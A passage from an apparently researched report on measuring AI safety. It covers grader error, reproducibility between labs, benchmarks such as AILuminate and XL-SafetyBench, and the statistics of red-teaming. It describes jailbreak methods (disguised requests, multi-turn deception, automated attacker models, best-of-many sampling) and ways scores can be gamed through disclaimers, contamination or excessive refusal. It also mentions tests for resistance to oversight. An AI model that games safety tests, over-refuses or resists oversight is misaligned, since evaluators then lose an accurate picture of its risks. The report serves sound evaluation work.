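The same evaluators varied the temperature between 0.55 and 1.15. In their statistical analysis, the success rate of "Model E" fell significantly at higher temperatures, while that of "Model F" hardly changed. The report's list of key findings reverses the two names. The analysis is more likely to be right, because it includes the estimates and a plausible explanation for the difference, which is that the evaluators had placed extra limits on Model F's random choices but not on Model E's. In a separate test of fraud and data leaks, Korea's institute tried eleven temperatures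 from 0 to 1, with five runs at each, and found no significant effect.

No single correction for temperature will therefore work for all models and tests. Seah and colleagues recommend a quick trial on a few tasks to find good settings for each model before the full evaluation. This is sensible for a capability evaluation, where a poorly chosen setting could hide a dangerous ability. But it can make comparisons between products unfair, because an evaluator who spends more time on one model's settings gives that model an advantage. A standard could prescribe either the settings or how much time an evaluator may spend tuning them. For a safety test, it should also include the settings that customers get.

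Wording needs a different solution because no single phrasing is correct. A test method can use several phrasings of every request and treat them as a sample, as it does the questions, so that the reported interval also covers variation in wording. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* applies its method to prompt templates in this way to estimate how much performance varies between them.

### Mistakes by the grader

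When violations are rare, even a small grader error rate can account for most of the violations reported. Suppose a model gives 10,000 answers, of which 200 (2%) are unsafe. The grader catches 90% of the unsafe answers, which is 180. It also wrongly flags 3% of the 9,800 safe ones, which is 294. The evaluator therefore reports 474 violations, a rate of 4.7%. That is more than double the true rate, and most of the flagged answers are harmless. A larger test would narrow the confidence interval, but the estimate would stay near 4.7%.

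If the evaluator knows the grader's error rates, it can reverse the calculation:

true rate = (measured rate − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

Here that gives (4.74 − 3) / (90 − 3), or 2%. The correction depends heavily on the false alarm rate. If people check 300 safe answers and find that the grader wrongly flagged 3% of them, the 95% interval for that rate is roughly 1% to 5%. The true violation rate would be about 4% if the false alarm rate were 1%, but if it were 5%, false alarms alone would explain everything the grader flagged. People would need to check thousands of safe answers before the corrected figure became useful.

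Grader errors also distort comparisons. If a second model had a true rate of 4%, the same grader would report 6.5%, so a model that is twice as unsafe would appear less than 40% worse. Grader errors can also give two equally safe models different scores. Some models wrap safe answers in long warnings, for example, and a grader might raise more false alarms on one style than on another. Pairing the questions would not correct this.

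Seah and colleagues compared two AI graders with human graders on tests of fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages. Each test recorded whether an agent behaved safely in 156 tasks. Depending on the language, one AI grader disagreed with the human graders on 15% to 36% of tasks and the other on 23% to 41%. The second was a smaller model whose developer claims support only for English, so some of its poor performance is to be expected.

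The AI graders were usually more lenient than people. When an agent began a harmful task and then stopped to ask for details, people counted it as a failure because the agent had partly complied, while some AI graders passed it because the harm was incomplete. In one case an AI grader detected that the agent had started the harmful task but still recorded an outright refusal.

The direction of the errors varied by language and type of harm. In Mandarin Chinese, both graders were stricter than people. In Farsi, the smaller grader was mostly too lenient on fraud and more often too strict on sensitive information. Using its error rates on fraud to correct its sensitive-information score would make that score less accurate. The correction formula therefore needs separate error rates for each language and type of harm, which requires more of the human grading that AI graders are supposed to reduce.

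The human verdicts are also an imperfect reference. Annotators sometimes disagreed about the same record, such as whether sending a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name was acceptable. Some annotators marked doubtful cases as impossible to assess, while others forced them into a pass or a fail. If a person and an AI grader disagree on 20% of cases, the grader was not necessarily wrong in all of them. Evaluators should also report how often two people agree, because without that figure readers cannot tell whether the disagreement comes from a bad grader or a vague rubric.

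Grading by a fixed answer key avoids differences of opinion, but the key can be wrong, and repeating the test cannot reveal that. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24, such as incorrect answers and ambiguous instructions. Accuracy was considerably higher on the 26 verified tasks than on the full set. The agents' confidence also looked more realistic, since a wrong key makes a correct, confident agent appear overconfident.

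### How far apart must two laboratories be?

ISO 5725, an international standard on the accuracy of measurement methods, gives a rule for deciding when two results differ by more than the method's normal variation. It uses two spreads, both expressed as standard deviations. One, s_r, is the spread between repeated results within a laboratory. The other, s_L, is the spread between laboratories. A single result from a randomly chosen laboratory has the combined spread

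s_R = √(s_r² + s_L²)

The reproducibility limit is 2.8 × s_R. Results from two laboratories that follow the method correctly should differ by more than this only about one time in twenty. The factor 2.8 is 1.96, for the 95% level, multiplied by √2 because both results contain error.

Suppose scores on the household benchmark vary by 0.5 points within a laboratory and by 2 points between laboratories. Then s_R is √(0.25 + 4), or 2.06, and the limit is about 5.8 points. If one laboratory gives a model 86% and another gives a rival model 90%, a buyer cannot conclude that the rival is better. Within one laboratory, the limit is 2.8 × 0.5, or 1.4 points, so the same four-point gap would count as a real difference between the runs.

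Repeating the test more often would hardly help the buyer. If each laboratory averaged ten runs, the limit would fall only from 5.8 points to 5.6, because almost all the variation is between laboratories. The buyer should have one laboratory test both models, or the standards body should find out why the laboratories differ.

Measuring the spread in scores between laboratories requires more laboratories than AI evaluators have usually brought together. If the estimated spread from three laboratories is 2 points, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 12 points. With ten laboratories, the range would be about 1.4 to 3.7 points.

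### What happened when governments tested the same model

The best direct evidence comes from the international network of government testing bodies, then called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In October and November 2024, the US, UK and Singapore institutes all tested Llama 3.1 405B, an openly available model from Meta. The network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes the results on two public benchmarks that all three used.

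On GSM8K, a set of primary-school mathematics problems, Singapore first obtained 89.9%, the United Kingdom 94.8% and the United States 96.4%. The three teams compared their code and the model's answers, and traced the gap to the software that extracted the final answer from the text and to limits on how much the model could write while reasoning. After corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%. The ISO formula gives a reproducibility limit of about 9.5 points before the corrections and 2.4 after. These figures are rough because they come from only three laboratories, but they show how much of the disagreement came from correctable mistakes.

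The second benchmark, SQuAD 2.0, tests reading comprehension and includes questions that the text does not answer. Its scores combine two kinds of accuracy on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Institute | Prompt | Score |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Detailed instructions, step-by-step reasoning | 82.7 ± 0.3 |
| Singapore | Basic instructions, four worked examples | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | Basic instructions, no examples | 73.3 ± 0.4 |

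These differences were deliberate, since the teams wanted to see how their choice of prompt would affect the results. The British and American results are more than 9 points apart, although each has a margin of less than half a point. That margin describes variation within one institute's procedure, so a reader cannot tell from it that another competent team would get a very different number. A standard would need a much fuller written procedure, including the code that reads the answers. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes also recommends that teams agree on their methods in advance and report a range of results across different prompts.

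The exercise probably understates the problem for safety tests. Both benchmarks have answer keys, so nobody had to judge whether an answer was harmful. The three teams also knew one another, met weekly and could inspect each other's work. Competing commercial laboratories may not be willing to cooperate this closely.

*Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) reports that Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the network's second exercise, which tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The third exercise, on agents, followed in July 2025, and Seah and colleagues later published the full report.

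In one half of the third exercise, Singapore ran the main tests on fraud and information leaks, and other members translated tasks and graded the results. France and Korea also ran variations with different models, settings or instructions for the grader. In the main tests, the agents handled about 46% of tasks safely with one model and 23% with the other, averaged across languages. With 156 tasks and a single run per language, the margin of error on a score of 46% is about 8 points, so most differences between languages with neighbouring scores could be due to chance. Translation also introduced errors. When a name changed in the task but not in the matching tool, the tool could fail, and the agent might look safer than it was because it could not finish the harmful job.

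The other half covered hacking. The EU's AI Office, the United Kingdom and Australia ran these tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). They agreed on a baseline of ten attempts per task at a temperature of 0.7, and each then varied different settings. The statistical analysis found that the choice of benchmark mattered far more than any of these settings.

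The evaluators also found faults in the practice computers, such as missing files. A keyword search detected them in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. The tasks were still solvable, but a laboratory that fixed these faults might report higher scores for the same models.

The third exercise involved more countries than the first but provides less evidence on reproducibility. France and Korea designed their runs on fraud and leakage to study other models and settings, not to check Singapore's scores. The main statistical analysis of the hacking tests compares models, benchmarks and settings but has no term for the institute that ran them. Each design suited its purpose of improving testing methods. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the network completed its first best-practice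 document in July 2026. A full reproducibility study would need perhaps ten laboratories to run the same safety benchmark on the same model from the written instructions alone, without conferring until they had submitted their scores.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's publicly released models, and both published the results that August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each company relaxed some of the safeguards outside its models so that the other could examine how the models themselves behaved.

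OpenAI's tests covered conflicting instructions, attempts to get around refusals, invented facts and deception. The Claude models did well when instructions conflicted. They refused to answer up to 70% of the questions designed to provoke invented facts, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more questions and made more mistakes. Anthropic used simulated situations to look for behaviour such as flattery, help with misuse and resistance to oversight. It found that o3 behaved as well as or better than its own models overall, and that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with misuse.

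The results on invented facts depend on how the evaluator counts refusals, so two evaluators with identical transcripts could publish opposite rankings. Suppose one model answers 30 of 100 questions and gets 10 wrong, while another answers 95 and gets 30 wrong. The first is wrong on 10% of all questions and the second on 30%, so the first looks much better. But if the evaluator counts only the questions each model answered, the error rates are 33% and 32%, and the second is slightly ahead.

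The main benefit of the exchange was that an outside team can find behaviour that the developer's own tests miss. Neither company presented it as an exact comparison, partly because each knew its own models far better than the other's. The exchange also provides no estimate of reproducibility, because each company ran its own tests. To get one, both companies could run a single shared test, with the same grader and settings, on the same models.

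## Do safety benchmarks measure safety?

Laboratories could agree closely on a model's score even if the score had little to do with safety. AILuminate is a good benchmark to examine because MLCommons built it to serve as an industry standard and published a long list of its weaknesses. The consortium develops it with the AI Verify Foundation, a nonprofit that makes tools for testing AI.

### How AILuminate produces a grade

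*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) tests how a general-purpose chat assistant answers requests that invite a harmful reply. The requests cover 12 hazard categories. Five concern physical harm: violent crime, sex-related crime, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons such as nerve gas. Five more are nonviolent crime, hate, defamation, privacy and intellectual property. The last two, sexual content and specialised advice, are harmful only in some products, so a company can leave them out.

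MLCommons has two sets of 12,000 English prompts, each with 1,000 prompts per category. Developers can practise on one set, a tenth of which is public. MLCommons keeps the other set secret and uses it for the official grade. Some prompts imitate a naive user who asks for something harmful outright, and others imitate a user who knows a little about safety measures and offers a pretext.

A group of AI models grades the answers. Human raters labelled sample answers to train some of these graders. Three raters judged each sample, and the majority decided the label. MLCommons does not reveal which models it uses or how it combines their grades. Otherwise, a developer could use the same graders to filter its product's answers and get a perfect score even if the product was not perfectly safe.

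The grade depends mainly on how a system compares with a reference:

relative rate = system's violation rate / reference violation rate

MLCommons bases its reference on the two best-scoring models with openly available weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It uses the higher of their two violation rates.

| Grade | Condition |
|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% of answers break the rules |
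| Very Good | At most half the reference rate |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference rate |
| Fair | From 1.5 to just under 3 times the reference rate |
| Poor | 3 times the reference rate or more |

Suppose the reference breaks the rules in 2% of its answers and an assistant does so in 1%, which earns the assistant a grade of Very Good. If small open models then improve until the reference rate is 0.5%, the assistant drops to Fair even though its answers haven't changed. MLCommons intends this because it wants expectations to rise with the technology. But readers need to know a grade's date and reference rate to interpret it.

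The graders raise too many false alarms on both systems, so dividing by the reference rate also offsets some of their errors, but not all. If they wrongly flag 3% of safe answers, a system with a true rate of 1% will have a measured rate of about 4%, and a reference system with a true rate of 2% will have one of about 5%. The first system then gets Good when it deserves Very Good.

MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists the English grades of 15 systems, all built on models from 2024. Four earned Very Good, including Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's much smaller Gemma 2. Eight earned Good, including OpenAI's GPT-4o. Two earned Fair, and one, OLMo, earned Poor. None earned Excellent, which allows at most 12 violations in 12,000 answers.

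MLCommons announced version 1.1, which added French, at the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025, according to TechBullion's *MLCommons Enhances AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities*. In June 2026 MLCommons still presented Safety v1.0 as its main benchmark, with public results in English and French. It described Chinese and Hindi support as in development. It had also released a draft benchmark for jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards) without naming the models it tested. Other MLCommons groups are working on tests for agents and images, according to MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*.

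### What the grade leaves out

A good grade means that a system appears about as risky as the reference, or less risky, in the tested categories. MLCommons warns that it does not mean the system is free of risk. The prompts are artificial, each test has one prompt and one answer, and the margin of error can span several grades. The rules follow American cultural norms, although MLCommons wants the benchmark to become a global standard.

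The benchmark also leaves out expert attackers. Ghosh and colleagues expect that an attacker who adapted to a particular model would get unsafe answers much more often. In a preliminary study for MLCommons, the company PRISM Eval used software that revised its own prompts and raised their effectiveness from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports that several leading models earned ratings of Good or Very Good on AILuminate under standard use, but that safety fell for every model tested with adversarial prompts.

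The category for specialised advice, which covers medical, legal, financial and electoral questions, has a more basic problem. The rules require graders to check for a disclaimer and ignore whether the advice is true. An answer with the wrong drug dose therefore passes if it tells the user to consult a doctor, while an answer with the correct dose fails if it doesn't. This rule makes grading easier because graders don't need specialist knowledge to spot a disclaimer. But the score only measures whether a model adds disclaimers, so a developer could raise it without making the advice more accurate.

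MLCommons has catalogued such weaknesses in its own benchmark. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) reports that the makers of version 0.5 noticed several problems that could give people a false sense of safety, and collected them along with any fixes. More than 100 researchers and engineers worked on those problems for version 1.0, and the list of possible failures kept growing in the following months.

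### Safety scores and general ability

A model may score well on a safety benchmark simply because it is more capable. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) investigated this in *Safetywashing*, their term for presenting gains in ability as gains in safety. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks and put them on a common scale. They used the weighted sum of scores that varied most between models, called the first principal component, as each model's capability score. It captured about 71% of the variation. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark and calculated the correlation between the two rankings, which is 100% for identical rankings and near zero for unrelated ones.

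On MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations that an AI model grades, the correlation with capability was 78.7%. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the answer they prefer, it was 62.1%. Correlations with the computing used in training were almost the same. The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so by this measure the two tests were hardly distinct from capability benchmarks.

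Those two results are less damaging than they look, because researchers use both tests to measure alignment with human preferences, and few buyers would mistake either for a safety test. But the paper also reports high correlations for many other safety benchmarks, though not all, and found it hard to predict which would be low. It recommends that benchmark makers publish the correlation. A low correlation would not prove that a benchmark is good, because random scores would also have one.

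Whether a high correlation is a defect depends on the purpose of the test. Ren and colleagues want to guide research, and there is little point in funding safety work that only achieves what a larger model would have achieved anyway. But someone who buys a household assistant is still safer if it gives safer advice about petrol because it knows more chemistry. The correlation is a more serious concern for deliberate misuse, because greater ability can make a model more dangerous, and a standard that mostly rewarded ability could favour more dangerous models.

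Newer results suggest that more capable models are not necessarily better at resisting misuse. *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested ten leading models with disguised harmful requests. The attacks succeeded 47% of the time on GPT-5.4 and 43% on Gemini 3.1 Pro, but only 6% on Claude Opus 4.6. All three were among the strongest models of early 2026, so ability is unlikely to explain the gap.

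The same study shows how much such correlations depend on the choice of models. Across all ten, more attacks succeeded against the models that detected fewer cultural taboos, with a correlation of −0.74. Without the three open-weight models, the correlation was only −0.27, which could easily be chance. Ren and colleagues included models ranging from very small to very large, which tends to produce high correlations, so their figures may not hold among today's leading models. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examines the convergent and discriminant validity of 56 benchmarks, meaning whether each one correlates with tests of the same property and not with tests of other properties.

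### How benchmark makers justify their tests

Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and an AI model narrowed them to 522. Twenty-nine experts then selected the 445 papers that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one, and answered a fixed list of questions about each.

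About 78% of the papers defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. The review gives "harmlessness" as a typical example. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 12% took all their items from data that was easy to obtain. Only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and only 53% presented evidence that the benchmark measured what it claimed to.

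Convenient data can bias a benchmark score in ways that are easy to miss. AIME, an American mathematics competition, does not allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A benchmark that reuses these problems cannot be used to predict how well a model will handle larger numbers, which are harder for language models. Similarly, a safety benchmark with prompts drawn only from an online collection of crude requests could not be used to predict how a model would respond to more sophisticated ones.

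These percentages describe what the papers reported, and a benchmark may be valid even if its makers never presented the evidence. Only about 8% of the benchmarks concerned alignment, so the figures may differ for safety tests. When two reviewers read the same paper, they agreed only moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Small differences between the percentages therefore mean little, but the papers used statistics too rarely for reviewer disagreement to explain it.

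### Faulty, leaked and outgrown questions

Even a well-defined benchmark can contain wrong answers. Epoch AI, the research institute behind the FrontierMath benchmark, released a new version in June 2026 that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming tasks. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions.

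OpenAI had chosen problems that models often failed, so the error rate in the whole benchmark is probably lower. But even if the other 362 problems had no faults, the faulty ones would number about 82, or 16% of the total. A programmer who solved every task correctly could score as low as 84%, while a model that had memorised the expected solutions might score higher.

Both benchmarks test ability in fields where experts can usually establish the right answer. Safety questions often have no such answer, which makes faulty items harder to recognise. Safety benchmark developers may also check only a small share of their items. For AILuminate, 15 volunteers each judged the realism of 30 to 50 prompts across four languages. That is at most 750 prompts, while the English sets alone contain 24,000.

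OpenAI's audit also found contamination, meaning that leading models had been trained on some of the SWE-bench problems. A model trained on leaked safety benchmark questions might learn to refuse those wordings but still comply when a user phrases the request differently.

Comparing a model's results on AILuminate's practice and secret prompts can help detect contamination. MLCommons drew both sets at random from the same pool, so a model that wasn't trained on the practice prompts should do about equally well on each. If a model broke the rules on 1% of the practice prompts and 2% of the secret ones, the difference would be about six times its standard error. MLCommons also holds prompts in reserve to rotate into the official set. However, a company that runs its own model receives the secret prompts during testing, so they are not completely secret. NIST's programme of blind test data is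 another attempt to deal with contamination.

A benchmark becomes saturated when most models score near the top and it can no longer separate them. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, had moved several well-known tests to a legacy list by October 2026. These include GPQA Diamond, the set of science questions in NIST's statistical report. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* shows harder versions of some retired tests in the current index. Developers also update their safety tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 mentions new, harder tests of the model's safeguards.

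Saturation is harder to interpret on a safety test than on a mathematics test, where perfect scores from every model mean the test has become too easy for them. If every model refuses every harmful request on a list, developers may have solved that problem, or the requests may be so crude that no determined person would use them. AILuminate results dropped under adversarial prompts, which suggests that the standard prompts were too easy for the models concerned.

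### Refusals that look like safety

A benchmark that counted only harmful answers would rank a model that replied to everything with nonsense first, because it would never give harmful help. *XL-SafetyBench* tests for this problem in ten countries, each with one main language. Its 5,500 items are 4,500 disguised harmful requests and 1,000 everyday requests that touch on a local taboo.

Choi and colleagues used AI models with web search to find harms specific to each country, such as fraud involving *jeonse*, the large deposits that many tenants in South Korea pay in place of rent. They wrote 150 harmful requests for each country. Software then produced three disguised versions of each request and kept only those that had worked on one of three trial models. Two native speakers per country reviewed the material at each selection stage. An AI grader sorted the models' answers into three groups: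 harmful or partly helpful, properly refused, and irrelevant or incoherent. The grader agreed with people on about 83% of a sample of 700 answers.

The ten leading models almost never gave irrelevant replies. But among 27 models built for particular countries, those with lower per-attempt attack success rates tended to give irrelevant replies more often, with a correlation of −0.81. The researchers call this "comprehension-masked safety".

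Part of that correlation is arithmetic, because a model that gives more irrelevant replies has fewer left that could be harmful. The results for individual models are better evidence. Of seven local models with an attack success rate below 35%, four gave more irrelevant replies than proper refusals. One local model, CroissantLLM, had a rate of 8% on the French prompts, compared with 53% for GPT-5.4. But it did little better than guessing on a multilingual test of general knowledge, and the researchers excluded 100 of its 450 answers for technical reasons. A buyer who looked only at attack success would choose CroissantLLM as the safer of the two, even though it may not have understood the requests.

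The items on local taboos test whether models notice a taboo while helping with something else, which refusals cannot measure. In one, a Turkish user asks for help with a larger task that involves throwing away bread, which many people in Türkiye consider disrespectful. The ten leading models recognised the problem 83% of the time when the researchers asked about such customs directly, but only 50% of the time when the custom was a minor detail of another task. Every model did worse on the indirect version. A benchmark of direct questions would have overestimated how well the models apply what they know.

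Prompts that fooled the three trial models may work better on some models than on others, which could distort the benchmark's ranking. The benchmark also uses only one language per country, so it can't show whether a poor result comes from the language or the local subject matter. AIM Intelligence (2026), the company that led the project and sells protections for AI systems, calls the benchmark a global safety standard, but no standards body was involved in that claim. The company quotes praise from the director of Korea's AI Safety Institute, whose staff helped write the paper.

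DualChem, which Scale AI developed with CAISSI and released in autumn 2026, shows another weakness in counting refusals. Its 600 chemistry questions have both legitimate and harmful uses, so a model that refused them all would be useless to chemists. Experts selected the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale tested about 30 leading models, which answered roughly 50% of the questions correctly, with the best at about 67%.

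The models often disagreed with the experts about how serious a question's potential harm was. The models usually answered a question even when they recognised that it could serve a harmful purpose. Scale's researchers had expected more refusals when the risk was high and the benefit low, and more answers in the opposite case, but found no such pattern.

CroissantLLM refused too little, possibly because it did not understand the requests, whereas the models in DualChem identified a risk but did not act on it. An overall refusal rate hides both problems. Scale produced the DualChem figures itself, and outsiders cannot easily check them because the company keeps the questions secret. The results also cover only what models write, so uplift studies are needed to test whether a beginner could use the answers.

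### Single prompts and whole conversations

In November 2026 Anthropic, a major developer, made much the same criticism of its field's tests. *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) points out that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on tests somebody built. Anthropic had little commercial reason to question existing tests, because its models do well on them. They have the lowest attack success rates in *XL-SafetyBench* and two of the four Very Good grades listed for AILuminate.

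One criticism of safety benchmarks is that they can reward unnecessary refusals. Kumari explains in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that a model refusing every question about suicide could earn a high score, although a person in crisis may need empathy and directions to human help. Anthropic therefore wants evaluators to count unnecessary refusals as well as harmful answers. In cybersecurity, for example, a model should explain how to defend a network but decline to plan an attack on one.

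Anthropic also objects to judging a model by its answer to a single prompt. In its example, a user claims to be helping a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each of the user's questions seems harmless, but together they reveal a plan to deceive vulnerable people. Anthropic recommends that a second AI model play the user and respond to the tested model's answers. The tested model fails if it gives an inappropriate answer at any point in the conversation.

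Cisco, which sells AI security products, tested 15 leading models and found that single-prompt attacks succeeded 2% to 65% of the time, depending on the model, and attacks over several turns succeeded 8% to 88% of the time, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Cisco warns that some models with strong single-prompt results were much weaker in longer exchanges, so a published single-prompt score can mislead a buyer.

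Longer conversations also give an attacker more chances, and this alone raises the failure rate. If a model had an independent 2% chance of giving a bad answer at each turn, it would fail 18% of ten-turn conversations under Anthropic's rule. A standard would have to fix the number of turns, or evaluators could make a model look better by ending conversations sooner. The simulated user will also ask different questions each time, so two models would no longer face the same test.

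Small design choices can alter a benchmark's results. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that, according to Anthropic, scores may change when evaluators switch from multiple-choice to open questions or reorder the possible answers. The company recommends that technical specialists work with experts in the relevant field, such as psychologists or biologists, who can judge what a good answer would be. MLCommons has tried something similar by having psychiatric experts at Stanford look for unacceptable answers about self-harm that ordinary raters might miss.

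### Why evaluators still use benchmarks

Before anyone tried to standardise safety tests, developers could choose whichever ones they liked. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) gave this as a reason for *HELM Safety*, a collection of five public benchmarks that they ran on 24 models. They cited a survey that found 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, of which only 12 had been used to evaluate leading models by March 2024. Even an imperfect test lets outsiders compare models if every company uses it, which they cannot do when each company publishes results from a different test.

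In IEEE Spectrum, members of MLCommons wrote that they believe common measurements also lead to improvement. They point to the speed of AI training, which improved more than fiftyfold on their earlier benchmarks after 2018. Safety may not respond in the same way. Anyone can time a training run, but they concede that safety is subjective and contested, so developers might raise their scores faster than they make their systems safer.

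Benchmarks are more convincing as a way to detect regressions, where a new version of a model behaves worse than the old one. Suppose an update raises a model's violation rate on 12,000 prompts from 1% to 1.6%, or from 120 violations to 192. The increase is 0.6 percentage points, plus or minus 0.3, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Automated grading makes it practical to repeat this check for every update. But in a single hazard category of 1,000 prompts, the same increase would have a margin of error of about 1 point, and the developer could easily miss it.

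This use also requires less validity. The developer does not need to know how much harm a violation rate of 1% represents, only that the rate tends to rise when the model gets worse. There is some evidence of this kind for AILuminate. When MLCommons tested two Mistral models with an output filter, both improved from Fair to Good, as expected if the benchmark detects harmful answers.

Bad scores are also easier to interpret than good ones. In *XL-SafetyBench*, attacks succeeded in about 99% of attempts on Mistral Large 3. Even allowing for plausible grader error, that model is not resistant to misuse, and a buyer can act on the result without deciding how to define safety. A model with a 3% attack success rate might be safe, might have been trained on similar prompts, or might comply with harmful requests in a longer conversation.

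To track versions over time, developers should use the raw violation rate and keep the prompts and graders the same. AILuminate's grades are unsuitable for this because a better reference model can lower the grade of a product that has not changed.

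## When can red-teaming results be compared?

Red teams choose their own attacks and often change them in response to the model's answers, so two teams that each publish a percentage may have measured different things. Before comparing the percentages, a reader needs to know how each team chose its attacks, how many attempts it made at each goal, and what it counted as a success.

### Manual, automated and competition red-teaming

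In manual red-teaming, experts such as chemists or security specialists question the model, study its answers and adjust their approach. They mainly report examples, describing what the model did and in what circumstances. Outside teams usually bring their own methods. The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, counts this as a strength because a different method can test whether the developer's conclusions hold up. But because their methods differ, two outside teams rarely run the same test.

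The most advanced red-teaming is now partly automated, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). In automated red-teaming, one AI model writes the attacks, the tested model responds, and a grader, often a third model, decides whether each attack succeeded. The attacking model can use that verdict to improve its next attempt. The security company Gray Swan sells such a service. According to Gray Swan's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*, the company trains its attacking model on attacks that people invented in its competitions, and measures how much effort it takes to make a model break its rules. Customers can use this measure to compare two versions of their own model, or their model with a rival's.

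In a red-teaming competition, the organiser lists forbidden behaviours, opens several models to outside participants and offers prizes. In one that Gray Swan ran with the UK AI Security Institute in 2025, participants made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break rules in 44 scenarios. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) describes a later competition in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models, and every model failed at least once. NIST, whose testing centre helped to analyse that competition, calls such events a unique way to assess security under pressure from attackers. They attract far more people than any developer could hire. But participants choose which models to spend time on, so a model may do badly partly because the best attackers concentrated on it.

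### What the attack success rate counts

The attack success rate is a simple fraction:

attack success rate = successful trials / all trials

The numerator of an attack success rate depends on the grader's verdicts. The denominator can count single attempts or whole goals, as in the example of the online shop. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues at Microsoft Research point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that published rates usually count goals, although the name suggests they count attacks.

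The 2025 competition produced at least three different figures. Participants succeeded in about 62,000 of 1.8 million attempts, or 3.4%. The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test* reports an average success rate of 12.7%. It also reports that every model failed at least once in every category, which is a 100% failure rate by that measure. These figures need not conflict, because an average of several rates can differ from the rate over all attempts. For example, if participants succeed in 9 of 900 attempts at one behaviour and 30 of 100 at another, they succeed in 3.9% of all attempts, but the average of the two rates, 1% and 30%, is 15.5%.

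Organisers also define success differently. In another Gray Swan competition, an attack had to work in every one of several test cases, and about 7% of submissions did. If one successful run had been enough, the same participants would probably have had a higher success rate against the same models.

Sometimes a developer counts failures in a different unit from the one readers care about. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives an example from 2023. Anthropic sent 328 prompts to its model Claude 2, five times each, and reported that four of the prompts, or 1.2%, led to at least one answer more harmful than a standard refusal. But users receive answers, and Anthropic did not publish how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful. If the other 324 prompts produced none, the rate per answer could be anywhere from 0.24% to 1.2%.

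### One attempt or a hundred

If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the probability of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attack attempt independently has a 1% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Two evaluators could therefore correctly report different success rates for the same model, 1% per attempt and 63% over 100 attempts.

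Real attempts are not independent, so the true figure can be higher or lower than independence would imply. Some goals are much harder to reach than others. If a red team reaches one of its 100 goals on every attempt and never reaches the other 99, it reaches 1% of its goals whether it makes one attempt at each or a hundred. Attempts that rely on the same idea also tend to fail together. But people and attacking models learn from refusals, so their hundredth attempt may be much better than their first.

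Nobody can reliably calculate the result of a hundred attempts from the result of one, so evaluators have to make all hundred. Publishing the share of goals reached after one, ten and a hundred attempts would help readers.

### Two conditions for a fair comparison

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that comparisons of attack success rates often use figures that don't measure the same thing. In their medical analogy, 65% of patients survive for two years on a new treatment and 40% survive for three years on an old one. Doctors would not conclude from these figures that the new treatment is better, because the time periods differ.

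The researchers treat a published rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, which depends on a threat model. The threat model specifies what counts as success, the population of harmful goals that the test requests represent, and the conditions of the attack, such as the attacker's resources and information. The researchers argue that two conditions are together sufficient for a meaningful comparison of two rates. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the two underlying probabilities are worth comparing, which they call necessary for any meaningful comparison. The second, measurement validity, is that each published rate is a sound estimate of its own probability.

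Their main example of incoherence comes from a 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues, which compared two methods of attacking Llama 2, an older open model from Meta, and reported success rates of 89% and 31%. For the first method, the evaluators generated 392 responses to each request and used a scoring model to choose the one most likely to count as a success. For the second, they generated one response. If each response has a 1% chance of success, there is a 98% chance that at least one of 392 will succeed, so the extra tries alone could produce a large gap.

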